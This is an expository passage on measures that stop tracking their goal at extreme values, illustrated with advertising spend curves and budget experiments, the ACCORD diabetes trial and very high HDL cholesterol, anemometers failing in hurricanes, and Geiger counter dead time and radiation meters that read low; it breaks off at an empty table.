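The curves differ by less than 4 per cent over the range the company has tried, and ordinary variation in sales could easily hide that difference. But profit peaks at a spend of about 432,000 on the second curve, compared with 247,200 on the first. If the first curve is correct and the company spends 432,000, it will make a profit of about 251,600, which is 54,000 less than it could have made. It might never notice the mistake because it would still be profitable.

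Past records can also suggest saturation where there is none. Dew and colleagues simulated adverts whose effect was proportional to spend at any given time, but the return per unit of spend changed over time, and spending followed those changes. A model with a fixed, curved response still fitted the data well. In a simpler example, a company spends 100 in ordinary weeks, when each unit brings in 3, and 200 before Christmas, when rivals also advertise and each unit brings in 2. It takes in 300 in an ordinary week and 400 in a week before Christmas, which looks like diminishing returns. Spending 200 in an ordinary week would bring in 600, but a curve fitted to the company's records predicts 400.

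Dew and colleagues also found this ambiguity in several real data sets. Checking which model predicts best does not resolve it, because both predict well as long as the company keeps setting its budget in the old way. Their predictions differ when the budget changes, so the company has to change it deliberately to find out which model is right. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026) likewise recommends using measured returns from experiments, where they exist, to choose between possible curves.

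Fitting a curve to past spending can also badly misestimate the overall level of return. Heusch (2026), in *Structural Estimation of Marketing Mix Model Parameters from Geo-Experiments*, tested this on simulated data for an online retailer, where the true return was known. The retailer advertised more when it expected high demand, and its bidding software raised spending when sales were good. Each euro spent on search adverts in the simulation brought in 4.20 euros of revenue, but an ordinary marketing mix model with controls for seasons and promotions estimated 10.66 euros. Even when Heusch gave the model the true values of the hidden factors that affected demand, it estimated 8.45.

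A retailer with a 20 per cent gross margin would therefore expect 2.13 euros of margin for each euro spent but get 0.84. It would believe its advertising was well above break-even when it was already losing money.

### Experiments that locate the turning point

In an ordinary withheld-advertising test, a company shows adverts to one random group and not to another. The test measures the average effect of the current campaign, which helps the company decide whether to advertise at all. Waisman and Gordon point out that it does not help much with deciding how much to spend.

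One proposed experiment divides people at random into several cells, each with a different budget per person and its own random control group that cannot see the adverts. A higher budget reaches people whom a lower one would have missed, so comparing the cells shows how the effect changes as the campaign expands. With enough cells, the company can estimate the effect of reaching the next person and compare it with the cost. The total budget does not have to increase, since some cells can receive less than usual and others more.

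Waisman and Gordon model how people respond to advertising rather than simply picking the budget with the highest profit. They argue that this budget would be best only at current advertising prices, so a company would have to repeat the experiment whenever prices changed. People's responses should be more stable, so the company can keep the estimates and put in the new price.

In simulations based on a Facebook advertising experiment, their method prevented nearly all of the loss in profit that comes from choosing the wrong reach. However, they had no data from a real experiment with several cells, and they give no general rule for how many cells to use or how far apart to set the budgets. The method also doesn't make individual purchases less irregular, and dividing the same number of people among more cells leaves fewer in each, so a company still needs large differences in budget or a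 very large audience.

Heusch withholds advertising from regions instead of individuals and repeats the test at times when the normal level of spend differs. He simulated four tests, each stopping search adverts in one group of regions for four weeks. Across the tests, average weekly spend in the other group ranged from 54,000 to 129,000 euros. Subtracting one group's sales from the other's removes the effects of seasons, promotions and anything else that affects both groups equally. He estimated the return at 4.14 euros, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.77 to 4.51, which includes the true value of 4.20. The estimated curves were very close to the true one between about 43,000 and 194,000 euros of weekly advertising, but spread apart beyond that range.

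This test favours the method because Heusch generated the data with the same type of curve he later fitted. A real market might follow a different curve, and adverts in one region may influence shoppers in another.

His published figures also make it possible to calculate where profit actually peaks. If the retailer spends the same amount every week and has a gross margin of 30 per cent, profit peaks at a spend of about 135,000 euros a week, well inside the tested range. With a gross margin of 50 per cent, it peaks at a spend of about 237,000, above both the tested range and the 214,000 the retailer spent in its busiest week in three years. To find that peak, the retailer would have to spend more in some regions than it ever had before, and would probably lose money on the last part of the budget for several weeks.

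## Blood sugar and cholesterol as measures of health

The goal G here is long-term health, above all survival. Doctors cannot measure a patient's future health, so they rely on blood tests that help predict it. Higher HDL cholesterol usually goes with better health, as does lower blood sugar among people with diabetes. Both patterns can fail at extreme values, though the reasons are much less certain for blood sugar than many accounts suggest.

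### Why doctors expected lower HbA1c to save lives

HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, that has sugar attached to it. It reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two to three months. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), an HbA1c of 6 per cent corresponds to an average of about 126 milligrams of sugar per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), 7 per cent to 154 and 8 per cent to 183.

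High blood sugar damages blood vessels over many years. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites observational studies in which a one-percentage-point rise in HbA1c was associated with an 18 per cent higher risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, a 12 to 14 per cent higher risk of death, and a 37 per cent higher risk of serious eye or kidney damage. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) report an estimate of 14 per cent fewer deaths for each percentage point lower.

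In people with type 1 diabetes, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial had compared an average HbA1c of about 7 per cent with one of about 9 per cent. The lower level reduced new or worsening damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves by 50 to 76 per cent. Although some guidelines also recommended near-normal blood sugar for selected patients with type 2 diabetes, nobody had run a trial large enough to find out whether it would prevent heart attacks and deaths in that group.

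### The ACCORD trial

Gerstein and colleagues tested the idea in the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial, which enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes at 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. Participants' average age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1 per cent. About a third had already had a cardiovascular event, and the rest had other signs of high risk.

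The investigators randomly assigned patients to an intensive group, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 per cent, or a standard group, which aimed for 7.0 to 7.9 per cent. Doctors in both groups could prescribe any combination of approved diabetes drugs, including insulin. Patients in the intensive group visited the clinic every month at first and then every two months, while those in the standard group visited every four months. Within a year the median HbA1c was 6.4 per cent in the intensive group and 7.5 per cent in the standard group.

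In January 2008 the trial's safety committee recommended ending the intensive treatment, 17 months before the planned finish. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 intensive patients (5.0 per cent) and 203 standard patients (4.0 per cent) had died, which amounts to one extra death for every 95 people given the intensive treatment. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates, was 1.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

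The observational figures had pointed to the opposite result. The groups differed by 1.1 points of HbA1c, so if each extra point raises the risk of death by 12 to 14 per cent, the hazard ratio should have been about 0.87 or 0.88. The intensive group would then have had fewer than 180 deaths.

The prediction was more accurate for the trial's main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths. A change of 18 per cent per point implies a hazard ratio of 0.83. The trial's estimate was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.04. Patients given intensive treatment had fewer non-fatal heart attacks (3.6 against 4.6 per cent) but more cardiovascular deaths (2.6 against 1.8 per cent).

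The evidence for extra deaths is good but not overwhelming. The p-value was 0.04, uncorrected for the committee's repeated looks at the data. Trials that stop early because a difference looks large also tend to overestimate that difference. However, mortality was still higher in the intensive group at the five-year follow-up.

### ADVANCE and VADT

Researchers ran two other large trials of intensive treatment at about the same time. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* describes ADVANCE, in which the intensive group took the drug gliclazide, and any others they needed, to lower HbA1c to 6.5 per cent or less. The median follow-up was five years. VADT, the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial, enrolled patients whose blood sugar was much higher at the start. Intensive treatment did not significantly reduce the main cardiovascular outcome in either trial. The figures in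 the table come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Median HbA1c at end, intensive group | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Median HbA1c at end, standard group | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Deaths, intensive compared with standard | 22% higher | 7% lower (not significant) | 6.5% higher (not significant) |
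| Severe low blood sugar, intensive group | 16.2% | 2.7% | 21.1% |

The ADVANCE result is hard to reconcile with a fixed turning point above 6.4 per cent, because its intensive group reached the same median HbA1c as ACCORD's without an increase in deaths. But median HbA1c fell by only 0.8 points in ADVANCE, compared with 1.7 in ACCORD, and far fewer ADVANCE patients had severe low blood sugar. VADT adds little because it was much smaller. Even ACCORD, with almost six times as many patients, had a confidence interval ranging from 1 to 46 per cent more deaths.

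How long people have had diabetes may also matter. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* contrasts these trials with the earlier UK Prospective Diabetes Study, whose patients were newly diagnosed. Long-term follow-up of that study found fewer heart attacks and other large-vessel complications among people who had started on intensive treatment.

### U-shaped curves outside the trials

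Some observational studies find higher mortality at both ends of the HbA1c range. *J-curve relationship between long term glycemic control and mortality in diabetic patients* followed people with diabetes who had a procedure to open blocked arteries after a heart attack. The risk of death was lowest at an HbA1c of 6.7 per cent. Patients at 6.5 per cent or below had about twice the risk of those between 6.5 and 7.0 per cent, and patients above 8.0 per cent had more than three times the risk.

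These numbers are based on only 29 deaths in the lowest group and 18 in the comparison group, so a doubling of risk would have a confidence interval of very roughly 1.1 to 3.6. Seven of the 11 extra deaths had non-cardiovascular causes. Some of these patients may have had low blood sugar because another illness, such as cancer, had made them eat less and lose weight.

Some conditions also lower the HbA1c reading without lowering blood sugar. In haemolytic anaemia, for example, red blood cells die early, so sugar has less time to attach to their haemoglobin. Like the very tall men in the height example, people with a very low HbA1c are therefore a mixed group. Some are healthy or respond well to treatment, and others have a disease that both lowers the reading and shortens life. Death rates can therefore rise at very low HbA1c even if lowering a healthy person's HbA1c to that level would do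 no harm.

Not every study finds that the risk of death rises at low HbA1c. *HbA1c Measured in Stored Erythrocytes Is Positively Linearly Associated with Mortality* followed 4,345 people with diabetes for a median of 9.3 years, during which 460 died. The risk of death rose by 11 per cent per point of HbA1c, with no significant departure from a straight line (p = 0.15). A study of that size could easily miss a rise confined to the few people with very low readings.

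### Where the extra deaths occurred

Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, related each ACCORD patient's risk of death to their average HbA1c during treatment. In the intensive group, the risk rose steadily as average HbA1c increased from 6 to 9 per cent, by about 66 per cent for each percentage point. It did not turn upwards at the low end, as one would expect it to if low HbA1c had caused the extra deaths. Intensive patients appeared to have a higher risk than standard patients only when their average HbA1c stayed above 7 per cent.

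In the standard group, the risk was lowest at an HbA1c between 7 and 8 per cent, but illness may explain why it was higher below 7 per cent. According to *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later reanalysis, doctors were supposed to reduce a standard patient's treatment if HbA1c stayed below 7 per cent. A patient whose HbA1c remained that low on reduced treatment may have been losing weight through illness. Few standard patients were in this range, and their average HbA1c was below 7 per cent at only about 9 per cent of visits.

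The results for the intensive group count against a reversal between 6 and 7 per cent. They provide little evidence about lower levels, because patients' average HbA1c was 6 per cent or below at only 4.4 per cent of visits. Most people in the group never reached the extreme level that the trial targeted.

Randomisation makes the two groups comparable as a whole, but it doesn't make patients with the same HbA1c comparable across groups. In the intensive group, most patients above 7 per cent had failed to respond to strong treatment, whereas nearly everyone in the standard group was above 7 per cent, as the doctors intended.

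In a made-up example, 60 per cent of patients are responsive, meaning that intensive treatment would bring their HbA1c below 7 per cent. The other 40 per cent are resistant and are sicker from the start. The table gives the share who die under standard treatment and under intensive treatment in two cases. In the first case, intensive treatment harms only the resistant patients, and in the second, low blood sugar harms only the responsive ones.

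| | Standard treatment | Intensive, treatment harms resistant patients | Intensive, low sugar harms responsive patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive patients (60%) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Resistant patients (40%) | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| All patients | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In both cases, the totals match ACCORD's and the intensive patients with high HbA1c die more often than those with low HbA1c. In the last column, 5.5 per cent of the intensive patients with HbA1c above 7 per cent die, compared with about 4 per cent of the standard patients above that level. An analyst would see excess deaths at high HbA1c even though low blood sugar caused every extra death.

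Riddle and colleagues found a much steeper gradient than the one in the last column, and they adjusted for many differences between patients at the start of the trial. This makes harm to resistant patients more likely, but they could adjust only for what the trial had recorded. If the standard death rates were 2 per cent for responsive patients and 7 per cent for resistant ones, the total would still be 4 per cent. Low sugar could then raise the responsive patients' rate to 3.7 per cent and leave the resistant patients' rate unchanged, and resistant patients would still be almost twice as likely to die. Riddle and colleagues urge caution, partly because they did not plan the analysis before treatment began.

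### Low sugar, the treatment, or sicker patients

Hypoglycaemia, or blood sugar that is too low, can cause confusion and fainting, and severe episodes may disturb the heart's rhythm. In ACCORD, 3.1 per cent of patients on intensive treatment had an episode that needed medical help each year, compared with 1.0 per cent of those on standard treatment. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that the extra deaths "were considered to be related to hypoglycemia".

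There is little direct evidence for this. The committee that classified deaths linked only one death in each group to probable hypoglycaemia, and Gerstein and colleagues found that severe episodes did not explain the difference in mortality. The count could be too low, because someone who dies from low blood sugar during the night may appear to have died of heart disease. ACCORD's definition of cardiovascular death included unexpected deaths that the reviewers presumed were due to heart disease.

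HbA1c is also a poor guide to this danger because it reflects only average blood sugar. Suppose one person's blood sugar is always 140 mg/dL, while another's is 150 for 21.6 hours a day and a dangerously low 50 for the other 2.4 hours. Both average 140 and should have an HbA1c of about 6.5 per cent. A patient with larger swings could have dangerous lows with an HbA1c above 7 per cent, so low blood sugar could have killed some of the people whom Riddle and colleagues counted as having high HbA1c.

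The second explanation is that the treatment did harm in some other way. Patients on intensive treatment took more drugs of every class, and their doctors changed their drugs or doses 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 times for patients on standard treatment. After three years, the intensive group had gained an average of 3.5 kg, compared with 0.4 kg in the standard group, and had retained more fluid. If such an effect killed people, ACCORD is an example of causal failure, because the doctors lowered HbA1c in a way that damaged health. A different method of reaching the same HbA1c might have been safe, as it apparently was in ADVANCE.

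In early analyses, no single drug accounted for the deaths, not even rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug then under suspicion. The speed of treatment does not explain them well either, although HbA1c fell faster in the intensive group, by about 1.4 points in the first four months compared with 0.6 in the standard group. Riddle and colleagues found that intensive patients whose HbA1c fell a lot in the first year had about the same risk of death as standard patients. The risk appeared higher for intensive patients whose HbA1c fell little or not at all.

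The patients who resisted treatment may have been sicker, which would explain why they died more often than other intensive patients. This alone cannot explain why the intensive group as a whole had more deaths, since randomisation should have put about equal numbers of these patients in both groups. Greater sickness could account for the extra deaths only if the treatment also did some harm. Kalvaitis, in a news report on the analysis, quotes an editorial by the physician Edward Boyko, who suggests that continuing to intensify treatment in people whose blood sugar does not improve may do more harm than good. Doctors pursuing a target of 6 per cent would keep adding drugs for those patients.

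One reanalysis of ACCORD adjusts for patients who switched treatment, and its title reports a protective effect on mortality. Such adjustments depend on assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee, so they are weaker evidence about the strategy than the original comparison of the two groups. They may still indicate what would happen to people who stayed on one treatment.

ACCORD is good evidence that pursuing near-normal blood sugar with the methods of the time increased deaths among high-risk patients. It is weak evidence for a change in regime in the relation between HbA1c and survival, because the data do not show that intensively treated patients with the lowest HbA1c did worse than similar patients with slightly higher readings.

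A similar result comes from intensive care, where doctors measure blood sugar directly. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL led to more deaths than a moderate one. Guidelines for critically ill patients then moved to a range of 140 to 180 mg/dL, as *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* recounts. These patients are very different from people managing diabetes at home, but this trial also compared ways of treating patients rather than naturally occurring blood sugar levels.

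### Target ranges

The American Diabetes Association's 2025 and 2026 standards recommend an HbA1c below 7 per cent for many non-pregnant adults. A lower level may be acceptable if a patient can reach it without frequent or severe hypoglycaemia. A higher level may suit people with a short life expectancy or those for whom the harms of treatment outweigh the benefits.

For patients who wear a continuous glucose monitor, the standards add goals for the time spent at different levels:

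- between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70 per cent of the time, or more than 50 per cent for older adults
- below 70 mg/dL for less than 4 per cent of the time, or less than 1 per cent for older adults
- below 54 mg/dL for less than 1 per cent of the time, which is about 14 minutes a day.

Doctors should reduce or change treatment if a patient exceeds the limits on low readings. The person with 2.4 hours a day at 50 mg/dL would meet the HbA1c goal and spend 90 per cent of the time in the main range, but would far exceed both limits. A doctor who looked only at HbA1c would see no reason to change the treatment, and one who followed "lower is better" might increase the dose.

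A ceiling of 7 per cent also reduces the pressure to choose treatments by how far they lower blood sugar. If lower is always better, 6.0 per cent is better than 6.8 per cent, and there is always a reason to add another drug. With a ceiling, both readings are good enough, so the doctor can choose the treatment with fewer side effects.

The drawback is that some patients may miss a further benefit, though it is usually smaller than the benefit of earlier reductions. Suppose a patient's risk of serious eye or kidney damage is 20 per cent at an HbA1c of 9 per cent, and each one-point reduction divides the risk by 1.37, in line with the 37 per cent figure from the observational studies. The risk falls to 14.6 per cent at 8, 10.7 per cent at 7 and 7.8 per cent at 6. The first point of reduction therefore prevents damage in 5.4 patients out of 100, the second in 3.9 and the third in 2.9.

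Suppose that the same three steps cause serious harm from low blood sugar in 1, 2 and 4 patients out of 100, and that this harm is as bad as the damage prevented. Going from 8 to 7 per cent is still worthwhile, but going from 7 to 6 does more harm than good. As with advertising spend, each step still brings some benefit, but the downside eventually outweighs it. If newer drugs halved the harm, the last step would be worth taking. The best HbA1c therefore depends on the treatment as well as the patient. Under the standards, someone between 6 and 7 per cent who has a low risk of hypoglycaemia and a long life expectancy does not need to have their treatment reduced.

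Experts disagree about whether HbA1c should have a lower limit too. In 2018 the American College of Physicians recommended aiming for 7 to 8 per cent in most adults with type 2 diabetes and considering less treatment below 6.5 per cent. The PcMED Project's *Hemoglobin A1c Targets for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that the American Diabetes Association was "deeply concerned" by the guidance. The Association defended a goal below 7 per cent, citing the same trials as the College, including ACCORD.

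Lower limits are less controversial for frail people. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* gives an HbA1c target of 7.1 to 8.5 per cent for older adults with frailty or dementia whose drugs can cause hypoglycaemia. At the end of life, it advises against routine HbA1c tests and recommends preventing symptoms of high and low blood sugar. A lower limit protects people who would not notice dangerously low blood sugar or could not treat it themselves, but for a healthy person on a drug that rarely causes lows, it could mean giving up a small benefit for no reason.

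### HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol through the blood, including from the body's tissues back to the liver. Within the ordinary range, people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks and live longer, so many people call it "good cholesterol". It stops tracking health at very high levels.

*Extreme high high-density lipoprotein cholesterol is paradoxically associated with high mortality* (Madsen and colleagues, 2017) covers 52,268 men and 64,240 women from two Danish population studies. During follow-up, 10,678 of them died. Mortality was lowest at an HDL level of 1.9 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) for men and 2.4 for women, and higher above and below those levels. The table compares people with very high levels with the groups at lowest risk, after adjustment for other risk factors.

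| | HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.5–2.99 | 1.36 | 1.09–1.70 |
| Men | 3.0 or more | 2.06 | 1.44–2.95 |
| Women | 3.0–3.49 | 1.10 | 0.83–1.46 |
| Women | 3.5 or more | 1.68 | 1.09–2.58 |

Few people have levels this high. Judging from the widths of the intervals, roughly 30 men and 20 women in the top group died. Using the groups with the lowest risk as the comparison also exaggerates the contrast slightly, because their results probably include some good luck. The level at which risk starts to rise is uncertain too, and the interval for the best level in men runs from 1.4 to 2.0 mmol/L.

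Other studies make it unlikely that the Danish result was due to chance, at least for men. The European Society of Cardiology's *High density lipoprotein cholesterol and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes a U-shaped curve in 1.7 million United States veterans. *Extremely high HDL cholesterol paradoxically increases the risk of all-cause mortality* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a study of 173,195 Koreans, reports a higher risk at very high levels among men without diabetes. In two cohorts of mostly healthy older people, *Sex-dependent associations of plasma high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and mortality risk* found higher mortality above about 2.1 mmol/L in men but not in women.

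Alcohol could explain part of the pattern, since drinking raises HDL cholesterol and heavy drinking shortens life. *Association between extremely high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and adverse cardiovascular outcomes* cites an analysis of 631,762 Canadians in which the higher risk remained after adjustment for drinking. But such adjustments are incomplete because people often understate how much they drink. The same review lists several studies that found no significant link between very high HDL and cardiovascular death.

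Genes may also be part of the explanation. Madsen and colleagues cite genetic evidence that extremely high HDL may lead to more cardiovascular disease. One possible mechanism is that the liver removes cholesterol from HDL particles too slowly. The extremely high level would then result from poor cholesterol transport, whereas a moderately high level goes with good health in most people.

This would be a change in regime, like gigantism in very tall men. If some men had a condition that raised their HDL and tripled their risk of death, while the rest remained at the lowest risk, the condition would have to affect 18 per cent of men with levels between 2.5 and 2.99 mmol/L and 53 per cent of those at 3.0 or more to produce the Danish hazard ratios. Nobody has shown that such a group accounts for the curve. If harm instead grows gradually with HDL in everyone, a smooth curve would describe the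 data equally well, and the error would be model insufficiency.

Trials of drugs that raise HDL cholesterol address the separate question of whether raising a person's HDL improves their health. The results have been disappointing. Dalcetrapib raised HDL without preventing heart attacks. Torcetrapib raised HDL by more than half, but more people died on the drug than on placebo, possibly because it also raised blood pressure. Anacetrapib modestly reduced heart attacks, but probably because it also lowered harmful forms of cholesterol.

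These failures suggest that HDL cholesterol is largely a sign of good health and not a cause of it. They do not show whether, or at what level of HDL, mortality starts to rise. A drug could raise HDL without helping the patient even if mortality kept falling as HDL rose. People with naturally very high levels could also have a higher risk even if the drugs had worked in people with ordinary levels.

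The Danish participants' extreme levels did not result from a doctor pursuing a target, so their results are better evidence of a change in regime than ACCORD's. An insurer who preferred applicants with the highest HDL would choose some people with above-average risk, without changing anyone's cholesterol.

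## Instruments that read wrongly at high values

Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a change in regime is an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, in winds stronger than it was designed for. The proxy M is the reading, and the goal G is safety, which depends on the true strength of the wind. Up to the design limit, a higher reading means a stronger wind and more damage. But if an anemometer never shows more than 50 metres per second, a reading of 50 could come from a wind of 50 or 70. The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so the stronger wind would push almost twice as hard on a roof.

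### Anemometers in hurricanes

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida in August 1992. *Hurricane Andrew's Landfall in South Florida. Part I* (Powell, Houston and Reinhold, 1996) lists 34 sources of wind measurements. Ten recorded the whole storm, ten stopped partway through, and 14 left no usable record. The wind disabled some of the instruments. At Tamiami Airport, its drag unscrewed the pipe that held the anemometer, and elsewhere it blew the measuring cups out of their frames. Other records are missing because staff had taken down several instruments beforehand and some stations had no recorder.

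The highest surface readings came from two stations whose masts failed shortly afterwards. Four of the ten complete records came from Miami International Airport, about 36 km north of the storm's centre and outside the ring of strongest winds. An estimate of the storm's strength based only on the complete records would probably have been too low. Powell and colleagues believe the winds did not get much stronger after the two masts failed, because both stood close to where an aircraft had measured the strongest winds aloft. Missing records can also lead to overestimates. Rumours spread of sustained winds of up to 214 miles per hour, supposedly measured at places with incomplete records or none.

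These anemometers broke, which is less misleading than reading too low, because anyone can see where the record stops, whereas a low reading may go unnoticed unless there is a better instrument nearby. A break can still mislead people who assume the last reading was the highest wind speed. When Hurricane Gustav crossed Cuba in 2008, an anemometer recorded a gust of 340 km/h, which the World Meteorological Organization accepted as a record. Weather Underground quotes an account that the gusts were still increasing steadily when the instrument broke at that value, so the strongest gust may have been higher.

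### Where the wind itself changes

In Manheim and Garrabrant's second example, the instrument works correctly but the wind behaves differently. Friction with the ground slows the air near it, so wind speed increases with height. A standard formula for the lowest part of the atmosphere is

speed at height z = speed at 10 m × ln(z/z₀) / ln(10/z₀),

where z₀ describes the roughness of the ground and is about 0.03 m for open grassland. If the wind is 10 metres per second at a height of 10 m, the formula gives 13.1 at 60 m. It also gives 19.8 at 3,000 m, but there it no longer applies. Above the atmospheric boundary layer, which is often about a kilometre deep, friction with the ground has little effect, and the wind depends mainly on large-scale pressure differences.

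Powell and colleagues had to combine measurements from both regions. They estimated that their adjustments were accurate to about 10 per cent for instruments on land and at sea, at heights of 2 to 60 m. For winds measured by aircraft at about 3 km, they used a separate model of the boundary layer, whose estimates came within 20 per cent of the nearest surface measurements.

Placing a second, stronger anemometer beside the first would show which of the two problems is occurring. Their readings will differ if the first is past its design limit. If the wind itself has changed, the readings will match each other but not the formula.

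Two instrument problems occurred in the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in Britain. The fire broke out during annealing, in which operators heated the reactor's graphite to release stored energy. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Planning for and Management of Radiation Accidents*, the power meter was set up for normal operation and read low during annealing. The temperature sensors were in the places that were hottest in normal operation, but other parts of the core became hotter during annealing, so even accurate sensors could have missed the highest temperature.

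### Dead time in radiation counters

A Geiger counter detects radiation one event at a time. After each count, it cannot detect another event for a short period, the dead time t. Let n be the true rate of events per second and M the rate the counter records. Two standard models describe how M depends on n.

In the non-paralysable model, events during the dead time are lost and have no other effect. A counter that records M events per second is blind for a fraction Mt of the time, so it misses nMt events per second. Setting n − M equal to nMt gives

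M = n / (1 + nt).

This levels off and never exceeds 1/t.

In the paralysable model, an event during the dead time also goes uncounted, but it starts the dead time again. The counter therefore records an event only if no other event occurred in the preceding period t. For events that occur at random, the chance of this is e^(−nt), so

M = n · e^(−nt).

This peaks at n = 1/t and then falls towards zero. The table shows both for a dead time of 100 microseconds.

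| True events per second | Recorded, non-paralysable | Recorded, paralysable |
|---|---|---|
| 349 | 337 | 337 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 5,000 | 3,333 | 3,033 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 20,000 | 6,667 | 2,707 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 337 |
| 100,000 | 9,091 | 5 |

The paralysable counter reads 337 at a true rate of 349 and also at a true rate of 50,000. One formula holds from the lowest rate to the highest, so by the earlier test this is model insufficiency. But someone who knows both the formula and the dead time still cannot tell which of the two rates produced the reading, whereas an advertiser who knows the true profit curve can find the best budget.

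Tests with a weak source do not easily show which model applies. At 349 events per second, the models' predictions differ by only 0.2 counts per second, and a 2 per cent error in the dead time would hide that difference.

Real counters can follow either model because both the detector and its electronics affect the count. After a discharge in a Geiger tube, the next pulses are small and only gradually return to full size. If the circuit does not count these small pulses but each one delays the tube's recovery, the counter behaves like the paralysable model. If the circuit instead blocks all pulses for a fixed time longer than the tube's recovery, it behaves like the non-paralysable one. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore treat the tube and its pulse-lengthening circuit separately. The same counter's reading may also level off at moderate rates and then fall in a very strong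 field, because its pulses become too small to register.

A dead time of 100 microseconds is realistic. Vernier, which makes instruments for school laboratories, gives 90 microseconds for its Geiger tube and calculates a maximum of 11,111 counts per second using the non-paralysable model. If the tube were fully paralysable, the maximum would be about 4,090.

### Choosing the place with the lowest reading

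A falling count can cause harm even when nobody is maximising anything. Suppose a worker uses a paralysable counter to find a safe place to wait. Each possible place has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, with a true rate of 50,000 events per second, and the safe places have rates between 500 and 3,000. The counter reads 337 at a dangerous place and at least 476 at a safe one, so a worker who picks the lowest reading will choose a dangerous place whenever the options include one. The chance of this rises from 2 per cent with two places to about 40 per cent with 50, so comparing more places puts the worker in more danger.

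A non-paralysable counter would show 8,333 at a dangerous place, and the worker would avoid it. A reading that levels off hides how dangerous a place is but still separates it from safe ones, while a reading that falls again makes it look like the best choice. The worker also can't tell from the number that anything is wrong, because 337 counts per second is an ordinary reading, unlike a height of 2.7 m for a man.

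The worker can still detect the reversal by switching the counter on at a distance and watching it while approaching. Radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance. If the true rate is 50,000 at 1 m, the counter reads 476 at 10 m, 1,637 at 5 m and 3,581 at 2 m, then drops to 337 at 1 m. Someone who first switches it on at 1 m sees only the 337. ICS Schneider, a company that sells measuring instruments, warns users never to assume that an unexpected drop in the reading near a strong source means less radiation.

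### Meters that read low in strong fields

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 86-22* (1986) warned American nuclear plants about a Geiger probe used with Eberline's ESP-1 meter. The meter's software corrected for dead time and was supposed to show "OVERRANGE" at about 80 roentgens per hour. An hour's exposure to gamma rays at that level delivers a dose of roughly 0.8 gray, which can cause radiation sickness. The warning appeared when the count rate passed a fixed value, but some tubes could not count that fast. In a field well above 80 roentgens per hour, the meter could therefore show less than 80 and give no warning. Replacing the tube could introduce the fault in a meter that had worked properly.

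Correcting for dead time is also sensitive to small changes in the measured rate near the limit. In the non-paralysable model, the corrected rate is M/(1 − Mt), where M is the measured rate and t is the dead time. With a dead time of 100 microseconds, a measured rate of 9,000 counts per second corrects to 90,000, and a rate 1 per cent higher corrects to about 99,900, which is 11 per cent more.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 84-75* (1984) had earlier warned about another Eberline instrument, the Teletector. Some replacement tubes had too little gas pressure and were less sensitive than the design required. A technician could adjust the meter to read correctly on the scale from 0 to 50 roentgens per hour, but it then read low on the scale from 0 to 1,000. A simple two-point calibration could miss this error, and only a test with an intense source would reveal it.

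### Scales that end too soon

A meter can also work properly but have a scale that ends far below the true level. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, most of the meters available to staff could show no more than 0.001 roentgens per second, or 3.6 per hour. The readings went off the scale, so staff knew only that the level was above that limit. Training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency give the dose rate on the site as several thousand milligrays per hour, about a hundred times the top of the scale.

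A Soviet report of 1 May, in a translation from the Wilson Center (1986), gives the radiation level in the disaster zone as "up to 1000 micro roentgen per second", exactly where those scales ended. Somebody may have reported a meter's limit as the radiation level. The match could also be a coincidence, since the report gives 200 to 300 roentgens per hour above the reactor, which would have required a meter with a higher range.

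In 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and spread radioactive caesium through several homes and junkyards. Four people died as a result. According to the IAEA's report on the accident, a physicist borrowed a meter that geologists used for finding uranium, with a scale that ended at 30 micrograys per hour. He switched it on while still some way from the bag containing the remains of the source, and the meter read full scale in every direction. He assumed it was broken and went back for another. When the replacement did the same, he realised that there was a major source nearby. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

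At Fukushima in August 2013, workers measured 100 millisieverts per hour beside a tank of contaminated water. Nine days later, a different instrument showed 1,800. DW's *Radiation spike at Fukushima* (2013) explains that the first instrument could not read above 100. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fukushima radiation levels surge 18-fold* reports that the plant's operator, TEPCO, attributed the rise partly to the new instrument, which could read up to 10,000.

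| Place | Top of the scale | What the meter showed | Higher measurement or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
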